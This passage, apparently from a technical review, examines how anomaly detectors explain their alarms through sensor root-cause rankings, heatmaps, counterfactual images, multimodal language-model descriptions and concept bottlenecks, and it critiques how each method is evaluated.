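Another option is to learn the map from normal data. Han, Absar and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series*, train a network called AERCA to predict each reading from earlier readings of all the components. What remains is

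uₜ = xₜ − f(earlier readings),

and the method flags components for which this remainder is unusually large compared with normal operation. That is a prediction error divided by its usual size, so the method is closer to ranking by raw error than its causal language suggests. The main difference is that training pushes the remainders of different components to be independent, so that each should reflect a disturbance at that component and not one passed on from elsewhere. The method assumes that no unrecorded factor affects several components and that effects take at least one time step. Han and colleagues warn that not every attack fits their definition of an anomaly.

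*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared AERCA and several other methods on SWaT by the share of manipulated components that each method ranked in its top three. ShaTS, a version of Shapley values for time series, found 39 per cent, AERCA 29 per cent and kernel SHAP 5.5 per cent. RCD and CIRCA, two causal methods designed for online services, found none.

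Their own method reached 54 per cent. To test a sensor, it searches the normal data for three periods in which all the other components behaved much as they do now. It then replaces the sensor's readings with those from each period and measures how far the anomaly score falls:

φⱼ = (1/3) Σ [f(W) − f(W with sensor j replaced)],

where W is the window of readings and f is the detector's score. This avoids comparing a plant in the middle of a cleaning cycle with one in full production. It doesn't fully separate causes from symptoms, though. If a false reading has already shut down half the plant, the other components are abnormal too, and the closest normal periods may not be very close. Replacing the readings of a pump that has stopped in response could also lower the score.

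The method improves greatly on kernel SHAP, but almost half the time it still does not rank the right component in the top three. About 31 per cent of the manipulated components are missing even from the top ten. On average, only about a quarter of the total attribution went to correct components in the top three. The team also tested the method on a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors and reports that it consistently found the right ones, both in past incidents labelled by experts and in anomalies the team added. The furnace data are confidential, and one team member works for the company that supplied them.

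*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a much better result on SWaT. Its causal model of the plant identified the level sensor LIT101 as the main cause of one attack, with an attribution accuracy of 94.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the best alternative. One attack on a sensor is a much easier test than the full set of attacks, which includes some on on/off pumps and some that falsify several readings at once. The article also contradicts itself by calling better sensor monitoring the most effective defence because it stops 31 of 41 attacks, while crediting its own causal method with stopping 37.

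### A false reading or a real fault?

An explanation can identify the right sensor without showing whether its reading is false. An operator who sees AIT504 at the top of the list needs to know this to decide whether to replace the sensor or keep the water from reaching customers. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) models each true value separately from its recorded one. If only the record is wrong, everything downstream should still match the true value, whereas the effects of a change in the process should spread.

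In New York taxi data, their method found a 12-second trip with a recorded distance of 9.4 miles. The fare and the coordinates fitted a very short trip, so the distance was a recording error. Two other trips had a fare of $52 that didn't match their distance or duration. The total charge was consistent with this fare, which was the flat rate for trips to or from JFK airport. The method correctly classified these two trips as changes in how the fare was determined.

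The method also needs a causal map. On a laboratory system with known causes, it found 90 per cent of the root causes of medium-strength anomalies when Suhr and colleagues supplied the correct map. When it had to learn the map, the learned map differed substantially from the correct one, even with clean data. For strong anomalies, an ordinary autoencoder with Shapley values matched the version with the correct map and beat the version that learned its own. Suhr and colleagues think this is partly because the system has only short causal chains, so there are few later effects to mistake for causes.

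The method cannot distinguish the two kinds of anomaly for a component that affects nothing else, because there are no downstream values to check. It also assumes that recorded values never influence the process, but controllers in an automated plant act on them. The false AIT504 reading was a measurement error, but it shut down equipment, so its effects spread as they would have if the water had turned salty.

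## What do heatmaps and counterfactual images explain?

An operator can act on a ranked list of sensors because each sensor has a name and a place in the plant. A single pixel means little on its own, so explanations of image detectors are usually images too. A heatmap colours the regions that raised the anomaly score. A counterfactual is a changed version of the image that the detector would accept as normal, and an inspector can compare the two to see what had to change.

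### Passing the score back to the pixels

One way to make a heatmap is to trace the score of a finished detector back to its input. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, do this for the one-class support vector machine, a close relative of SVDD. This detector keeps some of its normal training examples, called support vectors, and gives each one a weight. An input is normal if it resembles any of them and anomalous only if it is far from them all. A suitable anomaly score is therefore a soft version of the distance to the nearest one:

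o(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(−hⱼ), with hⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² / (2σ²) − log αⱼ.

Here uⱼ is a support vector, αⱼ is its weight, and σ sets how close an input must be to count as similar.

We can write the same calculation as a two-layer network. The first layer computes the distances hⱼ, and the second combines them into a soft minimum. The method works backwards through these layers. It first divides the score among the support vectors in proportion to exp(−hⱼ), so the closest ones get nearly all of it. It then divides each support vector's share among the pixels, in proportion to the squared difference between the support vector and the input at each pixel.

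In an invented example, an image has only two pixels, with values (1, 3), and the detector has two support vectors, (0, 0) and (5, 0). With σ = 1 and the weights left out, the distances are 5 and 12.5, so the score is almost exactly 5 and the first support vector gets 99.9 per cent of it. The squared differences from that support vector are 1 and 9, so the first pixel gets 0.5 of the score and the second gets 4.5.

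The support vectors serve as reference points, weighted by the detector's own formula, so nobody has to choose one. The method also works where a plain gradient fails. Halfway between two clusters of normal examples, the score peaks and the gradient is zero, which makes every pixel look irrelevant, but the squared differences are still positive.

For inputs the detector judges normal, the method lists the support vectors they resemble instead of producing a pixel map. The anomaly score rises equally in every direction from a support vector, so a pixel map would highlight nothing. An engineer who wanted to know why the detector had passed a cracked bottle could use the list to find a similar crack in the training data.

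To test the heatmaps, Kauffmann and colleagues trained the detector on images with a particular handwritten digit on the left and nothing on the right, then put wrong digits on both sides. Their method attributed the anomaly to both halves, while a simpler model, which compared each pixel with its own usual variation, attributed almost all of it to the right half. They consider the simpler model's explanation partial, but it may faithfully show how that model scored the image. The right half had always been blank in training, so any ink there would dominate the score.

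In another experiment, they smoothed photographs while resizing them because the method was sensitive to resizing artefacts. Those artefacts later turned out to be inflating detectors' scores on MVTec AD.

### A detector whose output is the map

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, changed Deep SVDD so that nobody has to trace anything back. Their detector is called FCDD, for Fully Convolutional Data Description. It uses only layers in which each output depends on a limited patch of the input, known as its receptive field. Ordinary networks usually end with layers that mix information from the entire image. FCDD leaves those out, so its output φ(X) is a small grid in which every position corresponds to a patch of the photograph. The heat at each position is

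A(X) = √(φ(X)² + 1) − 1,

which is zero when the network's output is zero and grows as the output moves away from it. The anomaly score is the sum of the heat over the grid, so the map adds up to the score by construction.

Training makes normal images cool and anomalous ones hot. If aᵢ is the average heat of training image i, and yᵢ is 1 for an anomalous image and 0 for a normal one, the loss is

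L = (1/n) Σᵢ [(1 − yᵢ) aᵢ − yᵢ log(1 − exp(−aᵢ))].

A normal image adds 0.1 to the loss if its average heat is 0.1, and 3 if its average heat is 3. An anomalous image adds 2.35 at an average heat of 0.1 and 0.05 at an average heat of 3. The second part of the loss requires anomalous examples, so Liznerski and colleagues used unrelated photographs for some tasks. For factory products, where real defects are subtle, they inserted coloured blobs into pictures of defect-free items.

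The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so FCDD enlarges it by spreading each value into a soft round spot centred on its patch. This step involves no training, because there are normally no outlines of defects to learn from.

On the MVTec AD product photographs, FCDD's maps reached an AUC of 0.92 for distinguishing defective pixels from normal ones. The best earlier methods in the comparison averaged 0.89, and the better of two autoencoders averaged 0.86. Adding one real example of each defect type, with the defect outlined, raised FCDD's AUC to 0.96. These were leading results in 2020, but *Explainable Anomaly Detection in Images and Videos* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists two later methods, FastFlow and CFLOW-AD, at almost 0.99.

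The pixel scores also depend on how the map is drawn. When Liznerski and colleagues changed only the width of the blurred spots that make up the map, the AUC ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. Enlarging the receptive field from a sixteenth of the image to all of it lowered the AUC from 0.88 to 0.75, because the hot areas became less concentrated. Choosing a better blur can therefore raise the pixel score without changing what the detector responds to.

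FCDD's heatmaps exposed a flaw that its detection score would not have shown. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, have a watermark in the lower left corner. Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD with horses as the anomalies and other photographs as normal. On some horse photographs, the map highlighted the watermark much more strongly than the rest of the image. It also highlighted bars and fences, because many horses were jumping over obstacles or standing in fenced areas. An engineer who saw this could remove the watermarks and retrain the detector. However, this detector was trained on labelled horses, which makes it closer to a classifier than most anomaly detectors are.

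### What a map leaves out

Suppose the normal images are red digits of any kind and ones of any colour. A green seven is then anomalous because it is neither red nor a one. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) presents an FCDD heatmap for such a seven. The heatmap highlighted the horizontal bar that distinguishes a seven from a one, but did not indicate that the colour mattered. Highlighting the whole digit would not have shown whether its colour, its shape or both were anomalous, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. A heatmap assigns only one number to each pixel, so it cannot show which property of the pixel was wrong.

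Missing objects are harder still. MVTec LOCO AD, a second dataset from the company behind MVTec AD, has 3,644 images of five kinds of product. Some contain "logical anomalies", such as a normal object in the wrong place or a required object that is absent. If a screw is missing from a bag of screws, nuts and washers, the reference answer marks the entire bag, because nobody can say where the screw should have been. *PUAD* (Sugawara and Imamura, 2024) calls such anomalies "unpicturable". Another of its examples is a breakfast box that should hold two oranges and an apple but holds three oranges, any of which could be the wrong one.

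The dataset's designers had to adapt their scoring to this, so their measure stops rewarding extra overlap once a map covers enough of the marked area (*LogicAL*, 2024). This scores detectors fairly, but a map could get full marks and still show an inspector only a highlighted piece of a bag.

Sugawara and Imamura improved detection by averaging the detector's features over the whole image, which discards their locations, and measuring how far the average was from normal. Adding this score to an existing detector raised the AUC for bags of screws from 0.69 to 0.81. The added score has no heatmap, so the detector improved most on a kind of anomaly that its heatmap could not explain.

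*SALAD* (2025) has since reached an average AUC of 0.961 on the same dataset with three branches, which examine appearance, the arrangement of parts and overall statistics. Its published maps sum the outputs of only the first two. Removing the third branch lowers the AUC for logical anomalies from 0.965 to 0.936, so the maps omit something the detector relies on. A map could therefore show an inspector where the fault is without fully explaining the score.

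Counting parts can work better here than highlighting regions in a heatmap. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* compares the number of parts with the normal number and labels each anomaly as logical or structural. It labelled 73.8 per cent of anomalies correctly. The paper treats this as evidence that the explanations are faithful, but it shows only how often they are right about the product, not whether they reflect how the detector reached its decision. Even with only two labels to choose from, the method would send an inspector looking for the wrong kind of fault in about a quarter of anomalies.

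Even a faithful heatmap can mislead through its colours. Liznerski and colleagues rescaled FCDD's heatmaps against the whole dataset in some figures and against a single image in others. When the scale comes from the image itself, even a bottle without defects has a hottest region, which an inspector could easily mistake for a defect.

### Changing the image until it passes

A counterfactual can show that the green seven's colour matters by turning it red. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, a counterfactual for an anomalous image x is an image x̄ for which

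φ(x̄) ≈ 0 and ‖x̄ − x‖₁ ≤ ε,

where φ is the anomaly score on a scale from 0 to 1, the second expression adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and ε limits that total. Likelihood compensation looks for a small correction in much the same way, but correcting pixels one by one can produce something that looks like static. Liznerski and colleagues therefore train a second neural network, the generator, to make changes that look realistic.

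The generator receives an image, a target anomaly score and a number that selects one of several "concepts", meaning different ways to make the image normal. Its training minimises

λ_gan L_gan + λ_φ L_φ + λ_rec (L_rec + L_cyc) + λ_con L_con,

where each λ is a weight and each loss discourages a different failure:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| L_gan | Images that another network, the discriminator, can tell apart from real ones |
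| L_φ | An anomaly score that differs from the target |
| L_rec | Changes to an image that already has the target score |
| L_cyc | Changes that the generator cannot undo when asked to restore the original score |
| L_con | Versions so alike that a further network cannot tell which concept produced them |

L_rec and L_cyc keep the changes small, and in most of the experiments their weight is 100, compared with 1 for the anomaly score and 10 for the concepts. L_con prevents the generator from producing the same image for different concepts. For the green 7, one concept produced a red 7 and the other a green 1. These two images show that the detector accepts an image if either the colour or the digit is right, which no heatmap of the 7 could show. With speed signs as the normal class, the generator turned a sign that ends an 80 km/h limit into one that imposes it.

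Liznerski and colleagues tested the generator on three detectors. The strongest was a network trained to separate normal images from a large collection of unrelated ones. The first column of figures below is this detector's AUC at telling counterfactuals from real normal images, so 0.5 is ideal. The second is its AUC on real images after it was retrained with counterfactuals in place of the normal images. The third is its AUC after ordinary training.

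| Images | Counterfactuals against normal images | Retrained on counterfactuals | Trained on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Coloured digits | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The counterfactuals for traffic signs did well on both tests. The detector also classified those for CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of things like ships and cats, as normal, but a detector trained on them was only slightly better than guessing. By a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, they were also 16 per cent further from the normal photographs than the anomalies were. For another detector, they were three times as far. Liznerski and colleagues consider images realistic enough if they match the anomalies on this measure, since a counterfactual should keep some of the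 anomaly's features. Even so, a detector can classify an image as normal when it isn't a good example of what is normal.

The separate concepts are also less informative than they sound. The concept classifier identified the right concept for 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10 counterfactuals, but it was trained alongside a generator that was trained to make the concepts distinguishable. When ships were normal, the generator mostly did this by changing the background, and differently coloured water doesn't give a second reason for an alarm. The experiments fixed the number of concepts at two, so the generator had to produce a second version even when only one thing was wrong, and it couldn't show a third reason if there was one.

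### What the counterfactuals revealed about a classifier

Liznerski and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in detectors that learn from known anomalies. On the earlier data, where red digits and all ones are normal, they trained a classifier to separate normal images from only blue anomalies. On anomalies of all colours, its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the detector trained on unrelated images.

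The classifier's counterfactuals looked roughly like normal digits for a blue zero, but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight. The classifier had probably learned to treat blue as abnormal and to give other colours low anomaly scores, so the generator could barely lower those scores by changing the images.

An ordinary test was enough to reveal the drop in performance, as with the grain in product photographs. The counterfactuals helped to show why it happened, but a strange or unchanged image can also mean the generator has failed. Liznerski and colleagues saw this with their weakest detector, Deep SVDD, which had an AUC of 0.55 on CIFAR-10. Its counterfactuals were sometimes just copies of the anomalies, because the detector had barely recognised them as anomalous. With a better detector, the generator sometimes changed both the colour and the digit when changing one would have been enough.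 An engineer can check for that by changing only the colour and seeing whether the detector's score falls.

### Repairs with stated properties

Ji, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Pro*, set out what a counterfactual should achieve before generating one. Their method applies to detectors whose score is a sum of separate scores for each pixel or sensor, plus an optional extra term, which includes anything based on reconstruction error. It flags the features whose scores exceed a threshold. The counterfactual, which they call a repair, should then have four properties:

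- The total score falls: s(x_fix) < s(x_bad).
- The part that was not flagged stays almost the same.
- The score of the flagged part falls.
- The score of the rest rises by no more than a small tolerance.

The repairs come from a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data in many small steps. The method trains this model on normal data, then nudges each step towards the four properties and copies the unflagged part of the original back in. This makes the repairs more likely to have the properties but does not guarantee it.

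The copying and nudging matter a great deal for complicated objects. Without them, the diffusion model reversed the orientation of one type of circuit board and left out a printed label on another. Both results might pass for normal boards, but an inspector comparing them with the original would see differences unrelated to the defect. The share of repairs that the detector accepted as normal rose from 8 to 86 per cent on data from the SWaT water plant, and from zero to 100 per cent on two other industrial datasets, WADI and HAI.

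These acceptance rates are less impressive than they look, because Ji and colleagues use the detector's score both to guide the repair and to evaluate it. They also report how much the score of the flagged part changed. For one of their two time-series detectors, the average change on WADI and HAI was 0.000, which does not count as a repair under their own third property.

All four properties depend on the detector flagging the right part. In the AIT504 attack, the false reading had a small error, so a method that flagged features by their errors could leave that reading in place and repair readings from healthy equipment instead. The result might satisfy all four properties and still direct the operator away from the fault. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a repair's quality depends on both the detector and the generative model.

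### Is the generator creating the effect?

An explanation produced by a second network may reflect that network's training as much as the detector's. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) designed a test with this problem in mind in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*. They examined six detectors for surveillance video, which work on features from a pre-trained network instead of raw pixels. They argue that heatmaps cannot show what an anomaly score computed from these features depends on, and cite earlier work in which video detectors used a scene's background as a cue.

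Their method summarises a video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes. One chain in the graph might link a man to throwing and then to a broken window. A diffusion model uses the graph to regenerate the video's features from noisy copies. The team then removes part of the graph, regenerates the features and measures how much each detector's score changes. Removing the chains that led to an outcome changed the scores of all six detectors far more than removing the same number of random items did. Both kinds of removal altered the features by about the same amount, so the size of the alteration can't explain the difference.

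The team also trained a version of the diffusion model to make the altered features differ from the originals. With this version, the change in a detector's score tracked how far the features had moved, regardless of what the removed items meant. A generator trained to produce a contrast can thus create the effect it is supposed to measure. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev avoid this by training the diffusion model only to reconstruct features.

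However, the network that writes the summaries is trained to make the removal of outcomes stand out. Without that training, removing outcomes had the same effect as removing random items. The result therefore depends on a design choice outside the detectors, and the paper treats it only as evidence that the scores depend on what the summary encodes. Most counterfactual methods don't even include a comparison with random changes.

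Some tests can avoid generating realistic images. *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) keeps the local parts of an image the same and changes the relations between them. If a detector has learned how the parts belong together, its score should respond predictably. This test answers a narrower question than why an alarm went off, but the answer is much easier to interpret.

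### When the smallest change leaves the defect in place

Which change is smallest depends on how we measure it. In the earlier invented example, a scratch added 125 to the anomaly score and invisible grain added 135, against a threshold of 200. If we add up all the changes, the smallest edit that gets the image under the threshold fades the scratch from 0.5 to 0.36 on the colour scale, a total change of about 70. If we measure the largest change to any one value, the smallest edit reduces the scratch and the grain everywhere by just over 0.007, and most of what it removes is grain. The total change is more than 1,000, but nobody would notice it.

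The scratch is still visible in both versions. The second shows this detector's weakness more faithfully, since an invisible change is enough to stop the alarm, but an inspector who saw the two nearly identical pictures would probably think the software had failed. Liznerski and colleagues aim for a score near zero, which would require removing the scratch, but the inspector would then also see changes that weren't needed to stop the alarm.

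There is no agreed way to choose between such candidates. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking that they change the model's output. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that no single method can have certain combinations of desirable properties, and identifies five fundamentally different types of counterfactual. These results concern explanations in general, but an engineer choosing a method for an anomaly detector faces the same trade-offs.

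For sensor data, changing as few readings as possible can be a poor goal. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing counterfactuals for time series are often invalid or implausible. Its generator, which favours realistic sequences, improved plausibility by 18.7 per cent and received the highest interpretability scores from human participants. The tests used handwritten letters and radar recordings of gestures, with classifiers rather than anomaly detectors. In a plant, a realistic counterfactual might change a valve, a flow and a tank level together, because a normal valve position with an abnormal flow would be another contradiction.

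Even a plausible counterfactual describes a different input without showing how to fix the plant. For the AIT504 alarm, the obvious counterfactual is a normal salt reading, whether someone falsified the value or a membrane tore.

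## Can a detector explain an anomaly in words?

A heatmap can show an inspector where a bottle is damaged. A phrase such as "crack in the neck" also gives the kind of damage, and words can describe things that no pixel shows, such as a missing screw. One way to get the words is to give the photograph to a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, and ask for a verdict and a description. Another is to use a concept bottleneck, a network that computes its verdict only from a list of named properties, such as "hole" or "uneven tone", so the list can serve as the explanation.

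### Describing the defect after the verdict

In a multimodal model, an encoder turns the photograph into numbers that the language model processes along with the question. The model then generates its answer piece by piece. If it has to answer yes or no before describing the defect, the words of the description can't have influenced the verdict. The description is therefore a post hoc explanation, even though the same network generated both.

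Some of these models are general-purpose, like GPT and Gemini. Others, including AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, have had extra training on defects, which can help. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) reports 78.9 per cent accuracy for Anomaly-OV, 72.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 65.3 for GPT-4o. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AD-Copilot*, suggest that general models struggle because they learn mostly from web images and encode each photograph separately. They can therefore compare a suspect part with a good one only in words, which are too coarse for slight differences.

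A general model's standard of what is normal can also differ from the detector's. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a discolouration that appears throughout a dataset. A detector trained on that dataset would accept the discolouration, but a language model might report it as a defect.

A general model also lacks product-specific facts, such as how many screws belong in a particular bag. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) tested Clef-flash, which is built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. On logical anomalies, such as missing parts, its AUC was 0.47, about the same as guessing. Adding one sentence about what the normal product contains raised the AUC to 0.71. However, at its default threshold, the model then flagged good products almost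 as often as faulty ones.

### Checking the claims one by one

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 explanations from 11 models for *AnomalyJev*. Each model received a product photograph and the same request to say whether there was a defect and then describe its type and location. Five were anomaly specialists (AnomalyGPT, AnomalyR1 and three versions of AnomalyThink), and six were general models (Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Gemma-3-12B).

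To score the explanations, the team trained a small language model to extract three claims from each text: whether there is a defect, what type it is, and which cells of a three-by-three grid it occupies. A fixed rule then compares the claims with the dataset's labels. For a hazelnut with a crack in the top left corner, the scores would be as follows:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
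| Yes, a crack in the top left | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, there is a defect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Yes, a hole in the top left | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Yes, a hole in the bottom right | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No defect | 0 | 0 |

"Faithfulness" here means that the claims agree with the labels, which Lee calls plausibility. It doesn't measure whether the claims reflect what the model computed. A model could react to a shadow beside a crack, correctly report a crack in the top left, and still score 1.

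The specialists averaged 0.503 for faithfulness and 0.543 for completeness, compared with 0.439 and 0.514 for the general models. Neither difference was statistically significant, although with only 11 models the test could have detected only a large difference. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a general model, had the highest completeness score, and the specialist AnomalyR1 came ninth.

AnomalyGPT ranked first for faithfulness, largely because its answers follow a template with few details that the rule can check. For example, it often states the number of anomalies, which the rule ignores. Two people rated a smaller sample by hand, and both ranked AnomalyGPT fifth.

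On MVTec LOCO AD, the dataset with logical anomalies, completeness ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 on MVTec AD. A model that gave the correct yes or no for every image, with no description, would have scored at least 0.5. Vague descriptions alone therefore can't explain the low scores, and the models must often have given the wrong yes or no.

The automatic faithfulness scores correlated closely with the human ratings, at about 0.94. Much of that comes from easy cases, since there is nothing to disagree about when a good product is correctly described as having "no defect". On products with visible damage, the correlation was 0.72. Both human raters were members of the research team.

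### What newer models get right

Gemini 3.5 Flash was the strongest model whose explanations Wang and colleagues tested, and they turned off its step-by-step reasoning. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only to grade other models' explanations.

Some newer models score well on MMAD, a large test of multiple-choice questions about product photographs. *Global Logic and Local Search* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 averaged 89.3 per cent on the questions about MVTec AD and 82.3 per cent on those about another product dataset, VisA, while GPT-5-mini averaged 81.7 and 77.3 per cent. But recognising the right description in a list is easier than writing it, and *RobustMAD* (2026) points out that multiple choice doesn't resemble the open questions that people ask during an inspection.

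A model can also describe defects well but detect them poorly. In *ADClaw* (2026), GPT-5-mini correctly answered 79 per cent of MMAD's questions on describing defects, but only 64 per cent of those about whether a product was defective. Training can widen this gap. *InspectorGPT* (2026) compares two specialist models, OmniAD and JUDO, with the general model they were built from. JUDO was 20 percentage points better than the general model at describing defects, but its accuracy at telling defective products from good ones was 64.5 per cent, compared with the general model's 70.5. OmniAD was 3 points better at description, but its detection accuracy fell to 68.8 per cent.

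In *LDU-Bench*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the newest general models in these comparisons a harder test. They asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether a computer chip in a microscope image had a defect, what form it took, where it was and what might have caused it. On scales from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 for presence, 0.20 for form, 0.49 for location and 0.41 for cause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.26 on the same measures. The best score for form was 0.41, from GLM-5V-Turbo.

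Part of the difficulty was that chip factories use different names for the same defects. When the team added short definitions, GPT-5.4's score on easily confused pairs of defects rose from 0.48 to 0.60. The results for causes are more worrying. Of 250 explanations the team checked by hand, only 1.2 per cent contained invented evidence, yet the best model scored only 0.22 for the cause on the same images. An engineer who checked the evidence against the image would usually find it there, and could then easily accept the wrong cause.

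None of this shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 explain anomalies. They may do much better, as Gemini 3 did compared with GPT-5-mini.

### Computing the verdict from named concepts

A concept bottleneck has two parts. One network looks at the image and gives each concept a value, and a second, much simpler part turns those values into a verdict. Stropeni and colleagues built a detector of this kind called CONVAD. In their formula, each concept's contribution to the anomaly score is

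δⱼ = wⱼ · cⱼ,

where cⱼ is the concept's value for this image and wⱼ is a weight that the detector learned in training. The explanation lists the concepts in order of the size of their contributions.

Here is an invented example for a hazelnut. Positive values mean that the concept is probably present, and negative ones that it is probably absent:

| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
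| Hole | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Uneven tone | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Smooth shell | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 4.5. If the detector starts from a fixed value of −2, the total is 2.5, which a standard formula converts into a 92 per cent probability of an anomaly. The hole contributes most to the score. The absence of a smooth shell also raises it, which an inspector could easily misread in a list that only names the concepts.

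An inspector who sees that the "hole" is only a shadow can change its value from 1.5 to −1.5, which lowers the total to −3.5 and the probability to 3 per cent without retraining. By contrast, deleting the word "hole" from a language model's written description doesn't change the calculation behind the verdict.

The contributions are exact only if the second part is a weighted sum. The formula assumes this, but the paper's supplement describes a network with eight neurons. If those neurons combine the concepts non-linearly, nobody can read off each concept's contribution directly.

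### What the concepts cost

An ordinary detector needs only normal images, while CONVAD also needs a list of concepts, a label for each concept on each training image, and examples of anomalies. To avoid labelling by hand, the team had a multimodal model, Gemma 3, describe 5 per cent of the images and extract up to five concepts from each. The team merged similar concepts, leaving fewer than fifty, and a multimodal model labelled each as present or absent in every image. On 400 images that the team also labelled by hand, the model's labels were 91.3 per cent accurate.

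That figure does not show that results were weaker for the concepts that matter most. In a closer check on hazelnuts, the model found on average 72 per cent of the cases where an anomaly concept was present, and 71 per cent of its positive marks were right. The prompt also told the model whether the product was defective and what the defect was, so it may have marked "uneven tone" partly because of that information.

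On MVTec AD, CONVAD's accuracy depended heavily on the anomalies available for training. Its AUC was 0.96 with all the real anomalies in the training set, 0.87 with about five real ones per product plus artificial ones from an image generator, and 0.81 with only artificial ones. That last score is lower than the 0.88 of an ordinary detector of similar size and the 0.97 of AnomalyGPT, which needs about 1,700 times as much memory as CONVAD.

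The scores behind the averages differ widely between products. Using only artificial anomalies, CONVAD scored 0.99 on hazelnuts but 0.66 on metal nuts, where the artificial defects didn't resemble the real ones. Adding one real example of each defect type raised the metal nut score to 0.84.

Correcting the concepts at test time also helped for most products, bringing the AUC close to 1 once more than half of the concepts were corrected. The AUC fell for transistors and toothbrushes, which have few concepts. If the corrected values came from the same labelling process, they already contained information about the right verdict, so a person working from the photograph alone might improve the detector less.

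### How the user study defined "misleading"

The team also showed explanations to 32 graduate students and researchers, who didn't need inspection experience. Each participant saw a product photograph, the detector's verdict and its explanation, and said whether the verdict looked correct and whether the explanation helped. They gave 582 responses, split about equally among CONVAD, Anomaly-OV and AnomalyGPT.

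An explanation counted as effective if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the verdict correctly. It counted as misleading if the participant found it at least partly helpful but trusted a wrong verdict or rejected a right one. In all other cases, including when the participant was unsure about the verdict, it counted as useless.

| Detector | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
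|---|---|---|---|
| CONVAD | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

The misleading explanations amount to roughly 6 responses for CONVAD and 23 for Anomaly-OV. Stropeni and colleagues attribute the difference to the direct link between CONVAD's concepts and its verdict, but the study can't separate the effect of this link from that of the detectors' accuracy, because each detector kept its natural error rate and the three mostly explained different photographs. If participants trusted every verdict and found every explanation helpful, a detector that is wrong 3 per cent of the time would mislead them in 3 per cent of cases, and one that is wrong 12 per cent of the time would mislead them in 12 per cent, even with identical explanations.

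Participants also saw heatmaps with CONVAD and AnomalyGPT but not with Anomaly-OV, which doesn't produce them. The team used a version of Anomaly-OV built on a model with only half a billion parameters in its comparisons, so larger models might write better explanations. Because everyone saw an explanation, we can't tell how many participants would have spotted the defect from the photograph alone. CONVAD and Anomaly-OV did not differ significantly on helpfulness alone.

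### When no concept fits

Suppose a hazelnut contains a metal staple, but the detector's list of concepts does not include metal. If the training data included no such defect, the concept values may all look normal, and a pure concept bottleneck, which relies only on those values, would miss the staple. This is a serious weakness in a detector meant to catch unforeseen faults.

CONVAD therefore has a second branch, a network trained to reproduce the first branch's internal features on normal images. When it fails to reproduce them, the image is probably unfamiliar. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, this visual branch triggers the alarm regardless of what the concepts indicate. The inspector then gets a heatmap of the mismatch, but the list of concepts may still describe a normal hazelnut.

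The concepts determined the final result for about 90 per cent of images, but keeping that share high reduced accuracy. When the only anomalies in training were artificial, the concept branch had an AUC of 0.77 and the visual branch 0.90, but together they reached only 0.81. Another way of combining them reached 0.91, but its results matched the concept branch's 77 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the first combination. The team kept the less accurate combination because the explanations describe only the concept branch.

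These experiments don't fully test the staple problem. The images used to write the concept list covered every type of defect in the dataset, and the artificial anomalies came from a list of defects that an expert is expected to supply. A defect that nobody had listed could be harder to catch.

A different problem arises if staples appear in the training data but have no concept. Training rewards the right verdict, so the network may learn to raise the value of "dark interior" whenever it sees metal. The alarm would be correct, but the inspector would cut the nut open looking for rot. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model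 may encode that information in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

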